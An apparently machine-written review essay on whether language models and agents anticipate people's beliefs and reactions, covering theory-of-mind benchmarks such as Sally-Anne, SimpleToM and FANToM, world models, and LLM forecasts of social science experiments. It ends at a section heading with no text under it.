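# Whether language models and agents predict how people will react and anticipate problems before acting

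## What it means to predict a reaction or foresee a problem

Foresight is the prediction, before acting, of how a situation will change, including how it will change in response to the action. A cook uses it to turn down the heat before the milk boils over, and a manager uses it to tell the staff about a merger before they read about it in the newspapers. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied foresight under different names, and language models have recently given it practical importance. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and then, through further training, to answer questions and carry out tasks. It becomes an agent when it acts through tools (editing a file, running a program, sending a message), receives the results and chooses its next action. These actions can cause damage or annoy people, so it matters whether agents predict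 such effects before they act.

For example, several programs at a company might read their settings from one shared file, where each setting has a name, called its key. An agent working in that file could rename a confusing key to save some time later. But a program that still looks for the old name may stop working, and a colleague who relies on the key may object that nobody told her.

If an agent is asked what would happen if it renamed a key in a file, and it correctly answers that a program would break, then it can predict on request. It may not make the same prediction if nobody asks while it is tidying the file. Even if it does foresee the problem, it may rename the key anyway. Once the program has broken, the agent may or may not predict better next time. Predicting when asked, predicting unprompted, using the prediction to decide what to do and learning from a wrong prediction each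 need their own test, because success at one is only weak evidence of success at another.

### Predicting people

The rename calls for two kinds of prediction. The agent has to predict whether a program will stop, which depends on whether its code uses the old name. It also has to predict whether the colleague will object, which depends on what she knows, what she wants and whether she thinks the file was the agent's to change. The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) made much the same distinction in their work on chimpanzees, writing that they were "less interested in the ape as a physicist than as a psychologist".

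Premack and Woodruff's paper gave the field its central term, "theory of mind". They defined having a theory of mind as attributing mental states, such as purposes, beliefs and doubts, to oneself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe such states directly, and because anyone who infers them can use them to predict behaviour. In a later reappraisal, quoted in *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes* (2001), Premack added that a theory of mind is also used to explain behaviour.

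Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched videotapes of a human actor trying to reach bananas that were overhead, outside the cage, or behind a box, which in one version held heavy cement blocks. The trainer paused the tape near its end, gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room. Sarah chose the solution in 21 of 24 trials, while guessing would have given about 12. All three errors were on the version with the cement blocks. She could not have succeeded by matching objects, because every object appeared in every scene. But Premack and Woodruff conceded that she might have been completing a familiar sequence or choosing what she would have done herself.

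To test that last possibility, they filmed the problems again with two actors, Sarah's favourite trainer and a man she showed no affection for. They paired each solution with a "bad" photograph, usually of a mishap such as the actor falling over the box. Sarah chose the solution eight times out of eight for the trainer but only twice out of eight for the other man. If she had simply been picking her own next move, she would have chosen the same way for both men. But the result doesn't clearly show prediction, because she may have been choosing what she would like to see happen rather than what she expected the actor to do.

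These experiments mostly concern purposes. Beliefs are harder to test because most are true, so a child who expects someone to look for a toy where it actually is may be reporting the toy's location without thinking about the person's mind. A false belief avoids this problem because the person will look where the toy isn't. *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) tested this with a puppet play taken from Wimmer and Perner. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally has no way of knowing that the marble was moved.

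A child could fail the false-belief task by losing track of the story, for example. The Transmitter's article *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control that Debbie Zaitchik devised in 1990. Sally photographs the ball in its first location, Anne moves the ball, and the child must say where it will be in the picture. The child again has to reason about an out-of-date record of the world, but the record is a photograph instead of a belief. Few everyday situations resemble either story, but *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) argues that the false-belief task is valuable because it can reveal whether a child understands that people think from a perspective.

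The colleague in the office is in Sally's position. If the agent renames the key while she is at lunch, she will come back believing it still has its old name and look for it under that name.

### Predicting events

Researchers usually describe predictions about things in terms of a world model. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their heads and try out actions on them before acting. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) traces the idea from Craik to Richard Sutton's Dyna, a 1990 design that combined real experience, learning a model, planning and acting in a single loop. The team also reports that researchers don't agree on what a world model is. Some apply the term to any system that generates realistic video.

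A narrower sense is more useful here. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, defines a world model in the standard way, as a model that takes a situation's current state and an action and predicts the next state. Plausible pictures of the future do not qualify by themselves. *World Models* (2026), another survey, also proposes separating predictive world models, which forecast the results of actions and support decisions, from simulators that only generate realistic sensory data. The action matters because someone who knows from past records that a service tends to fail on Mondays can forecast failures, but can't use that knowledge to decide whether to rename the key.

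In the example, the state is the settings file plus the programs that read it, the action is the rename, and the next state includes any programs that can no longer find their setting. Simulation means running a possible action through a world model instead of carrying it out. The model can be part of the system that chooses the action or separate from it. A spare copy of the company's software can serve as a separate model, because the agent can try the rename there and see what stops working.

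A purely physical world model, as *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) describes it, predicts the next state only from earlier states and physical actions, which leaves out the beliefs and goals that lead people to act. *Social World Models* (2025) adds a step in which the model predicts what the other agents will do, given the social situation, before it updates the state with everyone's actions together. The office example shows why this order matters. Suppose nothing breaks when the agent renames the key, because no running program needs it. The colleague, who hasn't heard about the change, then starts a script that uses the old name, and the script takes the service down. The outage is an event, but to predict it the agent must predict that the colleague will falsely believe the key still has its old name.

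Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics*, argue that most real situations combine physical and social dynamics. In traffic, for example, stress and social norms affect how people drive. When people and robots assemble something together, the work depends on trust as well as on the parts. This is a position paper and it argues its case strongly, but the examples hold up. A model of how cars move can predict the effect of braking without being able to predict whether a driver will brake.

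People, unlike objects, can also find out about a prediction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that in large social systems, predictions can change the behaviour they describe, and people may respond strategically to the model. It therefore proposes limiting social world models to small, well-defined groups and not using them for whole nations.

### From a correct answer to a better choice

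Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun (2024) point out in *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* that asking where Sally will look in the Sally-Anne test is itself a prompt to consider the wider story, including what Sally knows. They distinguish this prompted theory of mind from the spontaneous kind, which arises without a prompt. Ignoring the difference can lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate theory of mind. Psychologists increasingly doubt the old conclusion that autistic people lack a theory of mind, partly because the studies behind it relied on explicit prompts.

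Researchers study spontaneous prediction by recording where people look, without asking them anything. Gurney and colleagues note that a well-known experiment of this type with infants has replicated poorly. A large collaboration among laboratories has since tried a simpler contrast, between an agent who knows something and one who does not. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) found clear evidence that the anticipatory looks of 703 adults differed between the two conditions, but those of 521 toddlers did not differ as predicted. The evidence therefore seems strong that adults make unprompted predictions based on whether an agent knows something. The study leaves their response to false beliefs for later work.

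Adults who can work out what someone else knows do not always act on it. In a game that Boaz Keysar and colleagues devised, a "director" tells a partner how to move objects around a grid, and the partner can see some objects that the director cannot. The director asks for "the tape", meaning a cassette that both can see, but the partner can also see a roll of sticky tape that is hidden from the director. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* (Hawkins and Goodman, 2016) reports that in the 2003 version, partners tried to move the hidden object in 30% of such cases, and 71% of partners did so at least once.

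Hawkins and Goodman offer a more charitable explanation of these errors. A speaker who knows that some objects are out of sight would normally choose more exact words, so a listener who expects exactness has some reason to take the roll, which "tape" fits better. They ran the game online, first with the original scripted instructions and then with directors who could phrase the critical requests freely. Errors fell from 43% of cases to 24%, and to 10% after excluding two pairs of objects that listeners tended to confuse even when the wording was careful. The gap between having a theory of mind and using it is therefore smaller than the scripted game implied, though some of it remains.

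Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in the position paper *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, turn the same gap into two measurements. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what another agent will do, and they score it by the distance between predicted and actual actions. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to the other agent. Its score is regret, the reward that the best possible response would have earned minus the reward the player actually earned. Their illustration is rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, with one point for a win, none for a tie and minus one for a loss. A player who correctly predicts rock in every round, yet goes on choosing the three moves equally often, has perfect literal theory of mind. That player averages zero points a round. Paper would have earned one,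 so the regret is a full point per round, and all that accurate prediction has bought nothing. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) relates this distinction to what it calls the knowing-doing gap. (Choosing actions in order to change what the other person believes is more demanding again, and goes by the name of planning theory of mind.)

In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) describes a learning cycle in which an agent predicts what the others around it will do, acts partly on those predictions, receives a reward or a penalty, and uses it to improve its model of how they think. His formal definition has two layers. A model $m$ takes a scene and returns "insights" about a person in it, such as her intention or her likely next decision. A learning process $f$ takes a kind of agent and returns the model, and $f$ itself changes as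 evidence arrives. A system whose $f$ never changes would keep misjudging the same person in the same way.

Cuzzolin also wants such a system to seek evidence when it is unsure. A friend who taps nervously on the table may be bored or worried, and a cautious question can settle which. Asking is also an action with benefits and drawbacks, so the system can weigh it against other actions in the same way.

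### Putting numbers on the choice

The standard rule for choosing by prediction comes from expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives its slogan as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". In symbols:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,V(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action the agent could take, $o$ is a possible outcome, $P(o\mid a)$ is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and $V(o)$ is the outcome's value. The best action $a^{*}$ is the one with the largest sum of outcome values, each multiplied by its probability. The theory concerns how one ought to choose, and a system can satisfy it without computing these sums.

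Suppose that in the office example, renaming the key saves 10 minutes of people's time. There is a 0.2 chance that it causes an outage, which loses 120 minutes, and a 0.5 chance that the colleague objects, which takes 30 minutes of explanations and repairs. Asking her first takes 5 minutes and removes both risks.

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rename at once, true probabilities | 10 − (0.2 × 120) − (0.5 × 30) | −29 |
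| Ask first, then rename | 10 − 5 | +5 |
| Rename at once, as a careless agent computes it | 10 − (0.01 × 120) | +8.8 |
| The same agent with the outage risk corrected | 10 − (0.2 × 120) | −14 |
| The same agent with the colleague added | 10 − (0.01 × 120) − (0.5 × 30) | −6.2 |

The careless agent gives the outage a probability of 0.01 and leaves the colleague out of its calculation. It gets +8.8 for renaming the key and +5 for asking, so it renames the key. Its arithmetic is correct and it follows the rule, but its predictions are wrong, and correcting either one would have made it ask. A second agent might have all the right probabilities and rename the key anyway. An observer who sees only the file cannot tell whether an agent needs better predictions or needs to use the ones it has.

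The probabilities do not have to be exact. If we leave the colleague out of the calculation, asking is the better choice whenever the chance of an outage exceeds 5/120, or about 4%. An estimate of 0.1 would be half the true figure and would still lead to the right choice. The example slightly overstates the value of asking because it assumes that the colleague agrees. If she refuses, the agent has spent 5 minutes and saved nothing, which is worse than leaving the key alone but far better than −29.

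Three terms are useful for judging such predictions. A baseline is a simple method that a forecaster must beat before its score counts as evidence of skill. For Sarah, the baseline was guessing. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a well-calibrated agent gives each of many renames a 0.2 chance of causing an outage, about one in five will cause one. Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It doesn't measure whether they agree in size, so forecasts of 20, 40 and 60 minutes for outages that last 10, 20 and 30 minutes correlate perfectly, even though each forecast is double the actual length.

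## Stories about what people know and what they will do

Most tests of theory of mind in language models use short stories, because researchers can write thousands of them with known answers. The model reads about a few people and answers questions about what they know or will do, but never interacts with them. The tests therefore measure how well the model predicts people when asked. The stories often resemble puzzles that psychologists have been publishing for forty years, so a model may have learned the usual answers from its training text without learning anything general about minds.

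### The popcorn bag

*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) tested several models on 40 classic false-belief tasks. Models published before 2020 solved almost none. The first version of GPT-3, from May 2020, solved about 40%, roughly as many as a child of three and a half. A version from January 2022 solved 70%, comparable to a six-year-old.

In one task, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn. She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. Asked to continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. When the text had Sam open the bag and look inside, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. It seemed to distinguish the bag's contents from Sam's belief about them.

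Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then changed the story so that Sam had no reason to expect chocolate. When he made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a friend had told her about the popcorn and she believed the friend, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

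Ullman suggests that the model may have learned a pattern from Sally-Anne stories, in which people look for things in the wrong place. He compares the model to a machine that gets 100 easy multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be misleading to average those results and call the machine 99% competent, because the one failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers.

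The obvious way to check for memorisation is to use new stories. The published version of Kosinski's study, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used 40 tasks. A research assistant wrote them by hand without knowing the hypothesis, according to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Each task had a false-belief story, three control stories in which the person's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task, so one that always picked the place where the object wasn't would fail. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, again about the level of six-year-olds.

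In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B a wider set of tests and compared their results with those of 1,907 people. They also wrote new items with the same logic as the published ones. All three models were nearly perfect on both the published and the new false-belief items. GPT-4 matched or beat people on irony, hints and stories about misdirection. So memorising the published items word for word can't explain the successes, at least for GPT-4.

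A model could still be using a shortcut that works on new stories with a familiar structure. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter replying to Kosinski, ask for tests that rule out associative learning, as researchers on animal minds already try to do. Ullman's alterations were meant to expose such shortcuts, but failing them is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems. When Strachan and colleagues gave similar alterations to 757 people, the people failed on half of them too. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time and found that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. That is a real mistake, but it is partly about how transparent containers work rather than about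 how people think.

The wording of a question can also hide what a model can infer. GPT-4 did badly on only one of Strachan and colleagues' tests, the one on faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would feel hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually replied that the story didn't make this clear. Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every item right. LLaMA2-70B had beaten people on the original test, but apparently only because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story.

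### From what Mary knows to what Mary does

These tests mostly ask what someone believes. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wanted to know whether a model that gets this right can also work out what follows from it. Their stories have two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then answers three questions, each with two options:

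- Awareness: is Mary likely to know about the mould?
- Behaviour: will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- Judgement: she paid for them, so was that reasonable?

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "notices", which might give the answer away, so the model has to infer that nobody can see through a Pringles can. Gu and colleagues had four language models generate 3,600 stories in ten everyday settings, including shops, hospitals and second-hand sales, and kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all accepted as valid. A later version of the paper covers 21 models, up to GPT-5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of them, and guessing would score 50.

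| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

GPT-4o almost always answers that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but it is no better than chance at predicting that she will pay. It scores only 15.3% on judgement, far below what guessing would give, so it must be making the same mistake repeatedly, presumably by judging Mary as if she knew what the reader knows. The last three models in the table reason at length before they answer, which helps, but not reliably. OpenAI's o1 scored only 58.8% on behaviour, well below the earlier preview version.

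Confusing wording doesn't seem to explain the low scores on the judgement question. Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings on three of the models, and none of the scores rose above 30%. They also gave people the questions for 50 of the stories, and people's accuracy fell much less from one question to the next than the models' did. Memorisation doesn't explain the low scores either, because it would raise them.

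The awareness scores deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because the person in Mary's position never knows the hidden fact and the right answer is therefore always "no". Gu and colleagues wanted false beliefs for the same reason that psychologists do, but using only such stories means that a model with a habit of answering "no" will score well. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the test, scored 91.8% on awareness, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1% and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 85.4%. The smallest model is unlikely to understand people best. Matching stories about people who do know the hidden fact would show how much of the gap comes from this habit.

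### What reminders and step-by-step reasoning change

Gu and colleagues tried several ways of helping three strong models. In one, they asked the model to reason step by step. In another, they reminded the model of its answer to the awareness question by placing that question and answer above the new question. They also tried asking the model to reason step by step and think carefully about what each person was aware of. Each cell below gives the behaviour score and then the judgement score.

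| Help given | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude-3.5-Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
| Reminder | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning about awareness | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
| Reminder and reasoning about awareness | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

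One story shows why a general prompt to reason step by step helps so little. Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the box towards the community garden. The model has to predict whether the neighbour will offer to help or keep away and call animal control. GPT-4o chose animal control. It gave the same answer when asked to reason step by step, writing that the toolbox contained a dangerous snake and the neighbour would therefore be worried about safety. Its extra reasoning still relied on a fact that the neighbour didn't know. When the prompt mentioned awareness, GPT-4o answered correctly.

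Because the model supplied the answer itself, the reminder adds no new fact about the story, but it does indicate which fact matters. This fits the distinction that Gurney and colleagues draw between prompted and spontaneous theory of mind. Asking whether Mary knows about the mould prompts the model to consider her mind. When asked what she will do, the model has to take her knowledge into account without that prompt.

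### Why the gap matters for an agent

If the agent in the office example handled the renamed key as GPT-4o handled the toolbox, it would predict that the colleague will come back from lunch and type the new name, because that is the name now in the file. It would then have no reason to warn her. It might still answer correctly if asked whether she had heard about the change, but agents are seldom asked what someone knows.

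Gu and colleagues give the example of Matt, a professional athlete who often has dinner at a burger restaurant whose meat contains a banned growth hormone. His AI assistant has read complaints about this. If the assistant predicts Matt's behaviour as though he had read them too, it will expect him to refuse the burger, and so it won't warn him. He then fails a drug test, and the same assistant might conclude that he took the hormone on purpose.

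For the reminders in SimpleToM, the experimenters had already picked out the one person and the one hidden fact that mattered. An agent at work would have to find them among everything it has read that day. A developer can more realistically put a standing instruction in the system prompt, which sets out how a model should behave in every conversation. Gu and colleagues tested one that told the model to consider everyone's mental state and what each person was or wasn't aware of. It raised GPT-4o's behaviour score from 49.5% to 68.6% and Claude-3.5-Sonnet's from 67.0% to 88.9%, but both scores were still well below those with the reminder. GPT-4o's judgement score rose only from 15.3% to 20.5%.

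### Missing ability or unused knowledge

The success of reminders suggests that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) compares this explanation with the alternative, that models lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to an action, using three fairly small open models. In its set-up, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour on SimpleToM. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%, and adding brief training on an answered question from the same family of stories raised it to 69.7%.

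More than half of the gap closed, mostly because of the reminder. But when Saxena and colleagues added answered questions to the prompt as examples, the same model's behaviour score rose to 66.0% while its judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. That looks more like copying a pattern from the examples than recovering an understanding of people. Saxena and colleagues note that an improvement shows that the ordinary score understates what a model can do, but doesn't prove that the model had the knowledge all along. The gap is also smaller on other tests. On OpenToM, a set of longer stories, it ranged from 8.5 percentage points to slightly below zero, so the 70-point gap on SimpleToM isn't a general measure of how badly models apply what they know.

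*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same gap in real conversations from counselling, emotional support and persuasion. In the first task, a model read part of a conversation and chose a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or level of trust from four options. In the second, it was given only a description of those six states, not the conversation, and had to choose the continuation that fitted them. Most of the 14 models scored 80% or more on the first task. On the second, most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing, though Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 83%.

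Yadav and colleagues withheld the conversation that models had to forecast, so that models couldn't simply pick the continuation on the same topic. That is reasonable, but it makes the task odd, because people know the context when they predict each other. Scores rose steadily as the conversation was restored. The human comparison is also thin, since it rests on one expert who got all 20 sampled items right. The Gemini result is more useful because it shows that a language model can make this step, and when Yadav and colleagues gave Gemini's written reasoning to weaker models, those models' scores rose by as much as 76 points.

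### One model of minds, or several

A language model that answers both the awareness question and the behaviour question correctly could still be using unrelated rules of thumb for each. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that a theory of mind should be a single causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, and they test for three properties of such a model. A coherent model combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically. An abstract one works the same way when the setting changes. A consistent one gives matching answers whether it reasons from mental states to actions or from actions back to mental states.

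Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o's coherence with stories about Jason, who stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has beliefs about the contents, which may be wrong, and he likes one or both of the fruits. The researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, asked which container Jason would open, and recorded the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket". They compared these with a rule-based model of human reasoning and with simpler versions that ignored beliefs, desires or the effort of walking. GPT-4o agreed best with the full model. This is mildly encouraging, but the test is easy because the box is the right answer in 85% of cases. Jason has reason to walk to the basket only if he thinks the box contains no fruit he likes.

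The test of abstractness moves the story from the room to a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, each is action, romance or both, and Jason again has beliefs and tastes. Every case in the room has an exact counterpart at the festival. If Jason dislikes romance and believes that the earlier film is pure romance, he should wait for the later one, just as he should cross the room to avoid a box of oranges when he dislikes oranges. A model with one general theory should give matching predictions in the two settings, with a correlation close to 1. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.48. When it had to infer the mental states behind an action, its inferences about beliefs matched fairly well across the settings, with a correlation of 0.78, but its inferences about desires hardly matched, with a correlation of 0.18.

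In the consistency test, GPT-4o had to infer a person's mental states from an action, then predict the action from those mental states. If Jason walks over to the basket, for example, GPT-4o might infer that he likes apples and thinks the box holds only oranges. Given those mental states in the original question, it should then predict that he will go to the basket. Muchovej and colleagues accepted any inferred mental states that led back to the observed action, even implausible ones, but GPT-4o still did not reliably recover the action in either setting.

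This matters for an agent because it has to infer what people know from what they do, then use that to predict what they will do next. For example, it might see a colleague open the old settings file, infer that she hasn't heard about the rename, and predict her next action from that. If the two steps are inconsistent, the prediction may have little to do with the inference.

It is less certain how far the result generalizes. Muchovej and colleagues ran the tests in November 2024 on a single model, and much stronger models now exist. They expect other language models to do similarly but haven't shown it. They also give no figure for how closely people's predictions would match across the two settings. The design treats an 85-minute wait as equivalent to a 50-step walk, but many people would rather sit through a film they expected to dislike than wait that long in a foreign town. A perfect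 correlation is therefore a demanding standard, though 0.48 is far below it.

### Where newer models stand

The strongest recent evidence comes from tests of whether models can track who knows what in a group. FANToM, a benchmark that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2023, uses small talk in which people come and go, so some miss part of what is said. The model has to answer what a person believes, who could answer a given question, and who has access to a given piece of information. Under the strictest scoring, it gets credit only if it correctly answers every question about the same missed information. The best result in 2023 was 12.3%, by GPT-4. In a June 2026 rerun on 174 of the 870 sets of questions, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60%. Humans scored 87.5% in the original study.

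That is fast progress, but a gap of 20 points remains. Newer models do well when they choose between two statements about what someone believes. They do worse when they have to list everyone who knows something, although both tasks depend on the same facts. People score about the same on both kinds of question. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in Ecuador before Nathaniel arrives, and Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as if he had heard it. GPT-5.5 tended to make the opposite mistake, leaving people off the list unless the text explicitly said they knew, much as GPT-4 had not given a definite answer about Lisa and the curtains.

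The 20-point figure is only rough, because a language model graded the rerun, while the human score comes from the 2023 study. Some items also have doubtful answers. In one, a woman hears Collin describe his family's New Year's Eve tradition, and he later greets a newcomer, Nina, by that woman's name. The official answer is that Collin thinks Nina doesn't know about the tradition. A model answered that he thinks she does, which is arguably the better reading because he seems to have mixed up the two women. But FANToM has been public since 2023, so some of the improvement may come from models having been trained on its conversations.

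Nobody appears to have published SimpleToM scores for the frontier models of late 2026. The most recent frontier model with a full set of results is GPT-5, from August 2025, which scored 64.4% on behaviour. Its successors may well fail less often, since FANToM scores have risen a lot and Gemini 3 Pro did well on DialToM. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) and *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) both found that GPT-5 outperformed people in tests where it had to act on another player's likely moves or beliefs. A model that does well in such tests can apparently still mispredict what someone in a story will do, for example by expecting Mary to report mould that she can't see.

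## Forecasting how groups and individuals respond

The stories about Mary and Jason have right answers because researchers decided what each character knows. Predictions about real people are harder to score because two people who know and want the same things may still answer a question differently, so researchers have to compare a model's predictions with records of what people did. Asking people directly is often better, but it isn't always an option. Toubia (2025) points out that recruiting participants is expensive, some interventions would be harmful to try, and it is hard to ask the same person the same question repeatedly.

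Two large studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how well language models predict people's responses, largely because one tested predictions about averages and the other tested predictions about individuals. In the first, GPT-4 forecast the results of social science experiments about as well as a pool of human forecasters. In the second, 27 language models predicted how particular people would react to social media posts, and the best of them did worse than a simple program that weighs words.

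### Predicting the result of an experiment

Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer (*Nature*, 2026) collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants in total. The original researchers had preregistered the experiments, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting data. A survey experiment typically shows some people a message, shows others a different message or none, and then asks everyone the same question. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers. The 70 experiments yielded 469 such effects.

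To predict an effect, Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of an imaginary respondent, the material from one condition of the experiment and the survey question, and asked how that person would answer. They did this for many respondents, who together resembled the US population, and for each condition. They then averaged the simulated answers within each condition and subtracted:

$$\hat{\tau}=\bar{Y}_{\text{message}}-\bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

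Here $\hat{\tau}$ is the predicted effect, and the two terms on the right are the average simulated answers with and without the message.

The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues on a slightly different version of the archive, reported a correlation of 0.85. The predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which are a stricter baseline than a typical person's forecast because averaging many people's guesses cancels out some of their errors.

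GPT-4's training data could have included results from some of these experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues therefore looked separately at studies that had not been published or posted by the model's training cutoff. The correlation remained high (0.90 in the working paper), so memorised results can't explain the success. Well-known models with publicly available weights also produced high correlations.

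### Getting the order right and the size wrong

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the study that GPT-4's estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. The correlation can be high even when estimates are too large, as it was for the outage forecasts that were all twice as long as the actual outages. In an invented example, a health service is choosing among three flu vaccination reminders and wants to know how many more people will say they intend to get the vaccine.

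| Reminder | Simulated share | Predicted effect | Actual share | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | – | 50% | – |
| A | 62% | +2 | 51% | +1 |
| B | 66% | +6 | 53% | +3 |
| C | 70% | +10 | 55% | +5 |

Even without a reminder, the simulated vaccination rate is 10 points too high, but this error cancels out when that rate is subtracted from the rate with a reminder. The forecast ranks the reminders correctly but predicts twice the actual effect for each. If a reminder must add at least 4 points to be worth its cost, the forecast would lead the health service to send B or C, and B would lose money.

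The forecasts in the table miss by 1, 3 and 5 points, an average of 3. Predicting that no reminder would have any effect would give the same errors. This is true whenever a forecaster doubles every effect, even though it ranks the effects correctly. A high correlation is therefore useful for choosing which of several messages to try first, but it is little help in deciding whether any of them is worth sending.

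Models don't seem to exaggerate effects by a constant factor, so halving their predictions probably wouldn't correct them. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models overestimated effects by 2 to 10 times and got the direction of significant effects wrong in 10% to 32% of cases.

Newer evidence on effect sizes is more encouraging. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had models forecast 889 effects from 39 papers whose results came out in 2026, after the models' cutoffs. To compare studies, she measured errors in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individual results vary. The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations. The models did substantially better than a baseline that always predicts no effect, which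 a forecaster who doubled the size of every effect could not have done. They also beat a baseline that predicts the average effect found in the other papers. The mean error was higher, at 0.093, because a minority of the forecasts missed by a lot. Effects from the same paper also tend to be similar, so the test is smaller than the 889 effects suggest.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested predictions on 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions at once. Across the 606 effects in these studies, the correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. Interventions in a megastudy often share a goal, and their effects may be too similar for anyone to rank well. Bickley also reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than either alone, so the two must make partly different mistakes. The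 same forecasts could help someone pick the most effective anti-vaccination post from a list, although persuading a particular person takes more than picking the best post.

### Predicting one person's reaction

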